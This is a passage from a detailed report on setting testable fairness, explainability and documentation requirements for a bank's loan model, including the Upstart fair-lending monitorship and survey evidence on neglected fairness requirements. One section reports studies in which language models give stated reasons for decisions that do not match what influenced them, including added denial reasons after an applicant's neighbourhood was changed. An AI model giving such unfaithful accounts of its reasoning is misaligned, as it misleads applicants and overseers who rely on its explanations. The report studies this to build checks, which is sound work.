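| Loan officer | The explanation appears within three seconds and helps officers to predict the model's decisions | Officers with the explanation predict decisions on altered applications at least 10 points more accurately than officers without it |
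| Auditor | An outsider can reproduce any decision of the past five years, with its stated reasons, within five working days | Draw 50 decisions at random; all 50 match |
| Developer | A developer new to the model can trace a faulty score to its cause within an hour | Ten developers look for faults that a colleague has planted; at least eight succeed |

The letter has to give targets that, if all met, would be enough for approval. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) argues that when refusals follow fixed rules, an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still leave the refused person with no way forward. Suppose an applicant's debts are too high and her credit history is too short, and either is enough for a refusal. A letter that mentions only the debts is accurate, but she could pay them off and be refused again.

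More helpful advice is harder to check. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) gives several ways to explain a loan refusal to a fictional applicant with the lowest credit rating, F. In one, the lender tells her that it would have approved her with a C. In another, it adds that she could reach a C in six months by setting up automatic card payments. The lender can verify the first statement by rerunning its model, but the second is a forecast about her credit rating, which it could verify only by following up applicants who took the advice.

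The check with a planted error tests whether people can contest a decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for a credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged how well an explanation complied with European data protection law largely by whether it let people exercise their rights, including the right to contest an automated decision.

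A prediction test can check the explanations given to loan officers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where a reader predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where the reader sees one decision explained and predicts what the model would do if the input changed. Counterfactual simulation suits loan officers better, because an explanation may reveal the decision it explains. The original loan model approves 67% of test applicants, so an officer who always guessed "approved" would be right 67% of the time. The test should therefore contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals. With 400 predictions in each group of officers, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, or somewhat more because predictions by the same officer are not independent.

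Even if all 50 decisions in the auditor's check match, up to 6% of the bank's decisions could still be impossible to reproduce, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 matching decisions. The developer's check follows Bohlender and Köhl, who suggest testing an engineer's understanding by whether she can find and fix a bug. They warn that an engineer who is simply given the fix could repair the fault without understanding it, so the explanation in this test must not name the planted fault.

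### Agreement between explanation and model

A letter could pass the reader's test and still misstate why the model refused. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from work on text. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when the tester keeps only the facts the explanation names, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the tester removes those facts, so a large fall is good.

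Suppose the loan model gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.90, and three facts count against her: high debts, a short credit history and a recent change of job. The tester removes a fact by replacing it with a typical approved customer's value.

| Facts left unchanged | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Debts only | 0.60 |
| Credit history only | 0.50 |
| Debts and job change | 0.65 |
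| Credit history and job change | 0.85 |

Keeping only the debts lowers the score by 0.30, and keeping only the credit history lowers it by 0.40, so a letter that names the debts does better on sufficiency. Removing the debts lowers the score by 0.05, and removing the credit history lowers it by 0.25, so a letter that names the credit history does better on comprehensiveness. The results also depend on what the tester takes as a typical value.

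Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test should be justified by the claim made in the explanation and where people will use it. A refusal letter implies that the listed facts are the reason the applicant was refused a loan. Removing them tests that claim directly, so the bank has a good reason to require comprehensiveness. It should apply the test to the whole list, because when two facts are each enough for a refusal, removing either one alone changes nothing. The requirement should also specify the replacement values and the minimum fall in advance.

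### Records for a later reviewer

Transparency requirements are easier to test, because a tester can check whether a document exists and is correct. *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer, 2024) separates three related qualities. Transparency covers details of the algorithm and of the training and test data, traceability covers the documented sources of data and the processes behind the system, and reproducibility means that the same data always yield the same prediction. The bank needs all three so that someone can reconstruct a decision after the team has moved on.

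| Artefact | What it must hold | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | That software scores the application, what kinds of data it uses, and whom to contact | Establishes what the applicant could have known |
| Datasheet, which describes the data | Source and dates of the loan records, the definition of repayment, cleaning steps, thinly represented groups, and the missing outcomes of refused applicants | Helps to judge whether the data suited the purpose |
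| Model card, which describes the trained model | Intended use, type of model, the facts it uses, dated test results for each group with sample sizes, and known limits | Establishes what the bank knew about the model's errors |
| Event log | For each application: time, model version, the exact values the model received, score, cut-off, decision, reasons sent, and any overruling by an officer | Establishes what happened in one case |
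| Version record | For each version: code, data, definitions of the facts, trained parameters, cut-offs, computing environment, dates in use, and who approved it | Makes it possible to rerun the model |

Suppose an applicant from group B complains a year after her refusal. The reviewer finds her entry in the log, loads the model version recorded there, runs it on the stored values, and compares the score and reasons with those in the letter. If the log held only a link to her customer record, the reviewer might run the model on an income she had updated after the refusal. The log also needs to record the cut-offs in force at the time. When the bank moved its cut-offs to equalise the error rates, 60 people in group A lost their approvals and 100 in group B gained them, so a reviewer who applied the wrong cut-offs would get 160 of the 2,000 decisions wrong.

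The auditor's sample of 50 decisions tests both the log and the version record. An outside analyst could check the model card by recalculating its published figures, such as true positive rates of 95% and 80%, from the archived test data. Trial applicants could test the notice by completing the form and then saying whether they think a person or a program will assess it first.

Ordinary logs do not hold all this. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed some concern for principles such as privacy and fairness. The projects' logs left out group fairness measures and SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. A bank with logs like these could report its model's accuracy on any date but would struggle to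 justify refusing a particular applicant.

### What practitioners do

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Their definitions of explainability varied with their role and intended audience. Some linked it to trust, others to justifying decisions or finding faults in a model, and one defined it by safety and the avoidance of bias. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME, methods for estimating which facts mattered, to explain models to technical colleagues. They had no standard method for end users. One practitioner relied on custom dashboards, and others on plots, simple rules or meetings with the client.

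Ten of the 14 practitioners described communication with non-technical people as a challenge, and seven mentioned the lack of standard approaches. Requests for explanations often arose from legal requirements or followed poor system performance, and practitioners found it hard to meet requests that arrived after release. The sample is small and was recruited through the researchers' own contacts and referrals, so the counts cannot be generalised to the industry. The counts do fit the definition's emphasis on audience, since the practitioners had tools for explaining a model to developers but little for explaining it to people like the refused applicant.

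In a follow-up study, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) observed eight employees of the lorry maker Daimler Truck writing explainability requirements for a driver assistance feature. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and their requirements were vague and hard to test. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anybody. These are early findings from one company, but they suggest that vagueness at the start carries through to the final check.

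### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Nine of the 14 Stuttgart interviewees mentioned trade-offs with security and privacy, the most for any trade-off. One described a system for detecting car insurance fraud, where fully explaining why a claim looked fraudulent could teach fraudsters to avoid detection. Another feared that access to code, algorithms and data would help people attack a model. Privacy limits explanations that compare a customer with similar ones. In a small town, a similar customer's loan history may identify a neighbour even without a name.

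Trade secrets give companies a further reason to disclose little. State and colleagues cite Recital 63 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which a person's right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets or intellectual property. They add that, according to guidelines from European data protection authorities, companies cannot use this protection to refuse to provide information.

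Much of the conflict disappears once the bank specifies what each audience can see. An applicant needs her own values and targets but not the model's parameters. An auditor needs the parameters and can receive them under a duty of confidentiality. A loan officer can see past cases with the identifying details removed. The fraud example is harder, because detection partly depends on fraudsters not knowing the signals. The practitioner who raised it accepted that some explanation might still be necessary. An insurer could give a claimant the facts it relied on, so that she could correct them, but withhold the thresholds.

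### Explanations that mislead

People can also use explanations to game a system. If the bank publishes targets, applicants may meet them without becoming more likely to repay, depending on which facts the letter lists. An applicant who pays off a debt has done what the bank wanted, but one who splits a large loan into two applications has only hidden the risk. The bank can restrict the targets to facts it verifies, such as income shown on payslips, and check later whether people who met them repaid as expected. If they didn't, the model was relying on facts that were easy to manipulate, which the bank needed to know anyway.

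Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model that is not itself interpretable, are ambiguous enough to let providers select ones that are difficult to contest. In the example above, a bank that chose its test afterwards could defend either the debts or the credit history as the reason. Choosing the test before release prevents this, and an auditor can use the log of reasons sent to verify that the bank kept to that test.

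A persuasive explanation can do harm even if nobody intends to deceive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares readers' predictions before and after they see an explanation, and notes that explanations can make the predictions worse. A loan officer might accept a wrong score because the reasons sound sensible. The officers' test should therefore include applications that the model scored wrongly, and the explanation should fail if officers who see it overrule fewer of those scores than officers who do not. The test covers only the kinds of error that the bank thought to include, so it can miss some misleading explanations.

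### Reasons written by a language model

A chatbot that turns down a loan enquiry can give fluent reasons on request, but they may not explain the decision. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer comes from a separate run of the model that starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this run uses whatever drove the decision, and the model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone. The transcript doesn't show which facts the explaining run used. If a fact changed the answer and the explanation omits it, that run may have ignored the fact or used it without mentioning it.

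Experiments show that a model's stated reasons can differ from what influenced its decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Adding a fact that really was missing changed three models' choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second set of three models showed no such effect. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave language models real mortgage applications and changed the neighbourhood from white to minority. The models then added reasons for denial that the actual lender had mostly not cited for that applicant. The shift was small on average, but an applicant reading those reasons could not tell that the neighbourhood had influenced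 them.

However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves helped other models predict their behaviour, and the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such gain for two models. When researchers trained those models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The paper suggests that the results may conflict because the tasks differ. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at editing an input so that their own answer changes, so results from small models may not apply to the strongest current ones.

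A model's stated reasons can therefore be informative, but the bank should treat them as claims to test. If the chatbot gives a short credit history as the reason, a tester can lengthen the history, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the enquiry several times. In a safer design, the loan model makes the decision, the method that the bank has tested selects the reasons, and the language model only puts them into plain words. The bank can then check every fact and figure in the letter against the event log before sending the letter.

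## Whether these requirements cost accuracy

A data scientist who receives the bank's fairness limits may object that meeting them will make the loan model less accurate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, describe a widespread belief among researchers that reducing bias often costs performance. A demand for an interpretable model meets the same objection. The argument has three premises:

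1. The team's model is already as accurate as any model it could build.
2. The recorded outcomes are correct, so the accuracy that the team measures is real.
3. A requirement can only remove models from the team's options.

If all three hold, the best model that meets the requirement cannot be more accurate than the present one, and will probably be less accurate. H is the set of models the team could build, and F is the subset that meets the requirement. As long as H stays fixed, the highest accuracy in F cannot exceed the highest accuracy in H. The two may be equal, however, and the inequality does not show how large any loss would be. It also compares the best model in F with the best model in H, which may not be the model the team has.

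### The best point and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other available model dominates. If a team's model lies below the front, the team can improve at least one measure without worsening any other, but once the model is on the front, improving one measure means worsening another.

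Many of the models that researchers try are dominated, meaning that another model does at least as well on both performance and fairness and better on one of them. In *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained 20 decision trees to predict income from census data, each with a different balance between performance and fairness, and only five were undominated. They also cite Cruz and colleagues, who trained 10,000 configurations of five algorithms and found that most were dominated.

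The loan model is also below the front. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default loses it 4. The original model approves 1,240 repayers and 100 defaulters, for a profit of 1,240 − 4 × 100 = 840. Moving both cut-offs to equalise the error rates leaves accuracy at 87.0%, because the bank makes 20 more mistakes in group A and 20 fewer in group B. But it now approves 1,260 repayers and 120 defaulters, so its profit falls by about 7%, to 1,260 − 4 × 120 = 780. Accuracy does not reflect this loss because it counts a refused repayer and an approved defaulter as equally bad.

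The bank could also move only one of the cut-offs, which gives four models to compare:

| | Original | Both cut-offs moved | Only A's raised | Only B's lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 1,240 | 1,260 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 120 | 80 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Profit | 840 | 780 | 880 | 740 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 15 points | 0 | 10 points | 5 points |
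| Gap in false positive rates | 20 points | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |

The bank can improve on the original model whether it prefers accuracy or profit. If it prefers accuracy, moving both cut-offs closes the gaps without reducing accuracy. If it prefers profit, raising only group A's cut-off narrows both gaps and earns 40 units more, because a third of the 60 people it stops approving would have defaulted.

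The bank faces a trade-off only after it has made these free improvements. Equalising error rates then lowers accuracy by one percentage point compared with the most accurate of the four models, and lowers profit by 100 units, about 11%, compared with the most profitable. Any estimate of the loss from fairness therefore needs to specify both the measure and the starting point. Moving both cut-offs also harms some borrowers, because it gives loans to 20 more people who cannot repay them.

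### Faulty records and new options

The accuracy figures may be wrong. Lowering group B's cut-off gets 60 more repayers approved. Suppose a branch posted these customers' payments late, so the records list all 60 as defaulters. According to the records, the original model correctly refused them and is 90.0% accurate, while the model with both cut-offs moved wrongly approved them and is 84.0% accurate. The team would see a loss of six points, although the two models actually make the same number of mistakes. Errors concentrated in one group can create this false loss, whereas random errors would lower both figures equally on average.

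A requirement can also change which models a team is able to build. A limit on the gap in error rates might lead the bank to collect data that predicts repayment better in group B, such as rent payments, which would add models to H. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports a comparable result for images. Training on randomly altered copies of the pictures, a technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Methods that restrain the model during training showed pronounced trade-offs, and a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat the specialised ones.

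The team could have altered the pictures, or collected the rent payments, without any requirement. But a defender of the argument who makes this point concedes that the model was not yet the best the team could build.

### What experiments with fairness methods found

The best evidence that fairness can be improved with negligible loss of accuracy comes from public programmes. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, built models for four settings: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, support for pupils likely to drop out in El Salvador, and help for school projects seeking donations online. Each programme could reach only a fixed number of cases, such as 500 people in Kansas. They measured accuracy by precision, the share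 of selected cases that were at risk, and fairness by the ratio between the groups' true positive rates. They used one period's data to choose a separate cut-off for each group, then tested the cut-offs on data from a later period.

Before the adjustment, the favoured group's true positive rate was 50% higher in the Kansas programme, and the disparity among pupils in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. High p-values do not prove that there was no loss, but the small changes suggest that any loss was small.

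Lending may be a harder case. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy where a programme selects more people. When a programme selects few, the cut-off is high and the people just above and just below it are relatively likely to need help, so exchanging some of one group for some of another loses little accuracy. The loan model approves 67% of applicants. Of the 520 people it originally approves in group B, 8% would default, compared with 40% of the next 100.

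Ready-made methods for reducing bias have a much worse record. Chen and colleagues' 2022 study applied 17 of them to eight tasks, including predictions of credit risk and reoffending, and judged the results by 11 measures of performance and four of fairness. Performance fell significantly in 53% of the scenarios, while fairness improved significantly in only 46%. In 25%, both performance and fairness fell. Even the most successful method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios.

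The two studies are compatible. Rodolfa and colleagues set their cut-offs for the same measure they used to judge the result. Chen and colleagues judged all 17 methods by the same four measures, although the methods pursue various definitions of fairness. A team that has written down its measure can choose a method to fit it.

Whether a loss of accuracy is reasonable also depends on how much accuracy cruder methods would lose. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan, 2023) uses a baseline from earlier work, which replaces a growing random share of a model's decisions with other answers. If the bank replaced a random half of its decisions with approvals, the gap in true positive rates would halve to 7.5 points, but accuracy would fall to 78.5%. A useful method has to offer a better trade-off between the two.

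Nguyen and colleagues tested six existing methods on 64 cases of unfair models. Accuracy and fairness both improved in 13% of the results, and both fell in 11%. In 41%, the method lost some accuracy but beat the study's baseline, and in 28% it did worse than the baseline. The researchers' own method, which searches model settings automatically with fairness as one of its goals, repaired 60 of the 64 cases, while the best of the other methods repaired 44. A repaired model could still lose some accuracy.

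Overall accuracy also doesn't show how gains and losses are divided between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks that used tables of personal data. Gains for the disadvantaged group came with losses for the other group, and larger improvements in fairness came with larger losses. Applying the best existing method to the disadvantaged group alone helped that group without harming the other, and overall performance was comparable to that of applying it to everyone. In the loan example, this means lowering only group B's cut-off. That gives the highest accuracy of the four models but the lowest profit, because 40 of the 100 new borrowers default. The losses then fall on the bank and those 40 people instead of group A.

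### Interpretable and opaque models

Transparency and explainability requirements affect accuracy only if they change the model. Publishing a datasheet or adding a post-hoc explanation doesn't change its predictions. Requiring an interpretable model may reduce accuracy, but a bank might still require one because a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its decision.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin brought the dispute over accuracy and interpretability to prominence in 2019 by arguing that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *Transparent AI* (2025) cites the later view of Rudin and her colleagues that interpretable models can match or outperform opaque ones in many such applications. It adds that the accuracy gap between the two may be larger where the data have very many variables or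 the patterns are subtle. Defenders of opaque models hold that accuracy generally rises as explainability falls.

On tables of data, the kind that lenders use, simple models can score nearly as well as opaque ones on one dataset and far worse on another. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every outcome equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, the better of two simple models scored 0.448 and XGBoost scored 0.638. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, trailed XGBoost by at most 0.02 on six datasets and by 0.064 on the seventh.

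*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two earlier studies with similarly mixed results. In one, opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones on 16 classification tasks from drug research, but the difference was limited. The other, on real policy problems, found no direct trade-off and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

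Interpretable models can also take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model's structure sparse took significantly longer to train. None of these studies gives a figure that the bank could apply to its own loans. The bank would have to train both kinds of model on its own records and compare their profits and error rates.

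### Less discriminatory alternatives

Whether a fairer model is less accurate can matter under American discrimination law. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) gives the example of a refused applicant who produces a credit model that is as accurate as the lender's and has a smaller gap in selection rates between men and women. The lender may then be liable for not using such a model.

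Such alternatives often exist because training involves chance, such as the random choice of records. Repeating the same procedure can produce models with nearly equal accuracy but noticeably different selection rates. In response to the objection that a lender could search forever, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes training another model only while the expected reduction in the gap is worth more than the cost of training. If one more model costs $500 and the lender values each percentage point of reduction at $50,000, it can stop when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.01 points.

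On public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The rule covers retraining but not other ways to find a better model, such as collecting new facts. The lender still has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth.

### The Upstart monitorship

Between 2020 and 2024, Upstart Network and its critics tried to settle how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Upstart's American lending platform uses a model to predict default and early repayment for the banks and investors that fund its loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study concluding that Upstart charged graduates of minority-serving colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the study but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission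 test scores.

That December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, the monitor was to look for less discriminatory practices that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The clause set no figure for how much predictiveness an alternative could lose.

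The monitor found no evidence that individual facts in the model acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find that Black applicants' approval rate was below 90% of white applicants' rate, its threshold for starting a search. By testing combinations of variables and model settings, it found two alternatives of interest, which Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares with Upstart's model:

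| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in points of a confidential measure | 4.8 worse | 15.3 worse |
| Approval rate of Black applicants relative to white applicants | Improved | At least 90% |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart would have earned more from either alternative because it receives a fee for each loan. Its partners would have borne the direct losses. The profit estimates also assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's outcome correctly. The monitor called this assumption untrue, partly because the data contained no outcomes for people whom Upstart had refused.

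The monitor thought Model 2 was good enough but Model 4 was not. Upstart estimated its model's error by averaging the results of several test sets, and with five test sets that average had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that, by using the model, Upstart had already accepted performance anywhere in that range, so an alternative would reasonably serve the same business need if its average error was within 10 points of the existing model's.

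Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. Suppose that its model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 points on five test sets, and that the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The average error of Upstart's model is 1,000 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 1,005 is within the monitor's range. Upstart's test would reject the alternative because it was worse on every test set. Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether one model is worse than the other, because comparing them on the same data removes the variation they share.

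The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, it trained two models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model did 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of the later data. The monitor acknowledged that the experiment was limited because it used a simplified version of Upstart's model and because the monitor had chosen which variables to remove using data that included the later loans. When predicting only default, Model 2 performed essentially the same as the existing model.

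Under both standards, the acceptable loss depends on how much evidence there is. The monitor's range widens with less evidence. It estimated a range of 10 points for five test sets and about 5 for fifteen, so a lender that tested less would have to accept a larger loss. Upstart's test becomes stricter with more evidence, until a loss that no investor would notice counts against the alternative. The parties could have avoided both problems by agreeing on a maximum loss at the start, perhaps in terms of profit. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already set such limits, for example by rejecting an alternative that lowers a standard accuracy statistic by 5%. Upstart and its critics might still have disagreed about the limit, but they would have been arguing about how much a fairer model was worth.

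Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future versions instead of Model 2. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 90% threshold, but rejected the standard for acceptable performance. Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible because the investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to accuracy.

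Upstart had developed its own technique, in which a second model detects disparities and steers the lending model towards reducing them. It reported that the technique could bring substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart planned to use the technique to reduce disparate impact only when a group's relative approval rate fell below 80%, citing operating costs. It also proposed a special-purpose credit programme, a legally recognised way to offer disadvantaged groups better terms, but the other parties declined to join.

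The monitorship ended in this impasse on 27 March 2024. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one, and testing risks becoming "window-dressing". In American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Upstart's head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, answered that regulators had given no sign of accepting less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the careless lending before the mortgage crisis. Kareem Saleh, whose company tests lending models for fairness, told the same publication that "reasonable people could disagree". A looser standard can put people into debts they cannot repay, while a strict one leaves creditworthy applicants without loans because of accuracy differences that may disappear in use.

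The parties jointly asked regulators for guidance on when a lender should adopt an alternative, but federal regulators have since removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, also places new conditions on special-purpose credit programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Legal Defense Fund is representing plaintiffs who are challenging the rule in court, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders say pushes them towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. A lender may therefore face different duties in different states, but none of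 these changes settles how much accuracy a fairer model may lose.

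## How often the requirements are missing or postponed

Upstart and its critics could argue about how much accuracy to give up because Upstart had already agreed to look for fairer models. Many machine learning teams never reach that argument. The usual word for this is neglect, but it covers at least five situations, which the loan project can illustrate:

| Kind of neglect | What happens in the loan project | What it leaves behind |
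|---|---|---|
| Never considered | Nobody asks whether the model treats the two groups differently | Nothing |
| Considered but unwritten | The team discusses the gap in a meeting and agrees to watch it | The memories of the people present |
| Written but untestable | The specification says that the model must treat applicants fairly | A sentence that no model can pass or fail |
| Knowingly deferred | The team writes down the 5-point limit and schedules the test for the second version | A dated entry in the list of future work |
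| Dropped under pressure | The team plans the test, runs short of time and releases the model without it | A plan that does not match the release record |

On the day of release, all five leave the bank with the same model and the same 15-point gap in true positive rates. Testing the model would reveal the gap but not how it arose, so researchers have to question the teams or examine their code and documents. Unlike a team that drops a requirement, a team that defers one intends to come back to it.

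### Requirements that nobody considered

Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries between January and April 2022. Of the 169 who answered a question about which non-functional requirements typically played a critical role in their projects, 10.6%, or about 18, said that their projects did not consider such requirements at all.

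Some of these 18 may not have known the phrase "non-functional requirement", like some of the practitioners whom Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed. But the figure is probably too low as a measure of missing fairness requirements, because a team that cared only about data quality would count as having considered non-functional requirements.

The figure is also less precise than it looks. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.5% to 10.8%, which is much too narrow for 169 answers. The interval appears to describe the precision of the average over 1,000 resamples the researchers drew from their own data, which would improve if they drew more resamples. The usual margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points either way, giving a range of 6% to 15%. Even that range assumes a random sample, but the researchers sent the survey to partner companies and posted it on social media, and most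 of the answers came from their own countries.

For *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (2024), Ferrara and colleagues recruited practitioners in May and June 2023 through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and asked anyone without experience of machine learning and fairness not to take part. Even so, 32 of the 177 respondents who had worked on machine learning systems (18%) said they had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. The researchers excluded these people, so their main results describe only practitioners who had already encountered fairness as a requirement.

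The 26 interviews by Boufaied and colleagues avoid this bias because the invitations did not mention fairness. Three participants described projects that overlooked fairness entirely. One of them, a developer, said, "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". Another participant said he was hearing about fairness for the first time.

Some of the missing fairness requirements may have been unnecessary rather than neglected. The study counts all 26 participants equally. Their fields included finance and health care, but also wireless communication and remote sensing, where a model may have no groups of people to compare.

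Public discussions between developers offer a check that does not depend on questionnaire answers. Foalem and colleagues randomly sampled 382 of 44,877 issues, the bug reports and requests that developers post on GitHub, from machine learning projects. They found 31 that discussed privacy, security, fairness, transparency or explainability. Ten of these concerned transparency or explainability, and seven (1.8% of the sample) concerned fairness. Developers open issues mainly to report faults, so a low share is unsurprising, and teams may discuss fairness elsewhere. But a new developer who relied on the issue list to learn what a project needed would rarely read about fairness.

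### Requirements that teams discuss but do not write

Alves and colleagues also asked how teams document requirements of any kind. About 17% of 171 respondents (11% to 23% with the usual margin of error) said their projects did not document them at all. The most common place to record requirements was a notebook, an interactive document in which data scientists run code and keep notes, used by 37%. User stories (short descriptions of what a user needs) were used by 36%, and lists of requirements by 30%. A fairness limit recorded in a notebook counts as documented, but the head of credit risk, who has to sign the test result, may never open the file.

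Requirements for fairness seem to go unrecorded more often. Ten of the 26 participants (38%) in the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues said their organisations had no official documentation of them, more than twice the 17% in the survey. One described passing them on only in internal meetings. Eleven used shared platforms such as Google Docs or the task tracker Jira, four had dedicated documents such as an ethics approval, and three kept records of data or test runs. The gap between the interviews and the survey would make sense if teams write down what a system should do more readily than qualities such as fairness, but with a sample of 26, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 59%.

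People may work on fairness even when no requirement is written down. Fourteen of the 26 said they handled fairness through practical work on data and models, such as cleaning records or balancing the number of examples from each group. Ten described noticing a problem in the data and then looking for a remedy, while only three described turning a concern into documented, measurable goals.

For the bank, starting from the data might mean collecting more records of past borrowers from group B. The team could do that and still have a model with the 15-point gap, and without a written limit on the gap, nobody would have to check.

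### Written requirements that nobody can test

Only three of the 26 participants used explicit fairness measures, such as statistical parity or equalised odds. Eleven kept fairness requirements on shared platforms, so at least eight of them had written requirements but no explicit measure to check them against. One researcher's requirement was that a model should predict traffic levels consistently on all types of road, but it didn't specify how to measure consistency or how large a difference would count as inconsistent.

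Eleven participants judged fairness by ordinary performance scores. One said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. By that standard, the original loan model would be fair, with an accuracy of 87.0%, despite the gap between its groups. After the interviewer explained what fairness meant, the participant gave better-informed answers. Some participants therefore learned the concept during the interview about their experience with it, which may have made their practice sound more deliberate than it was.

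The remaining category, "limited or absent" evaluation, covers 12 participants, including some who did run checks. One team sent a chatbot the same question on behalf of Christian and Muslim users and considered the chatbot fair if the answers matched. This resembles the paired-question test that the bank could use for its own chatbot, although the participant said the team had no clear metrics. A team like this needs to add a sample size and a limit to its test, while one that has never compared groups has to start from the beginning.

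There is less evidence about explainability requirements that nobody can test. It comes mainly from the 14 interviews by researchers in Stuttgart and the observation of eight employees at Daimler Truck, both too small to show how common the problem is.

### Requirements that teams postpone or drop

Boufaied and colleagues asked participants what they did when fairness competed with performance, usability or a deadline. They sorted the answers into three groups:

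- **Fairness as a core value (4 participants).** These practitioners put fairness first and extend the deadline if they need more time to check it.
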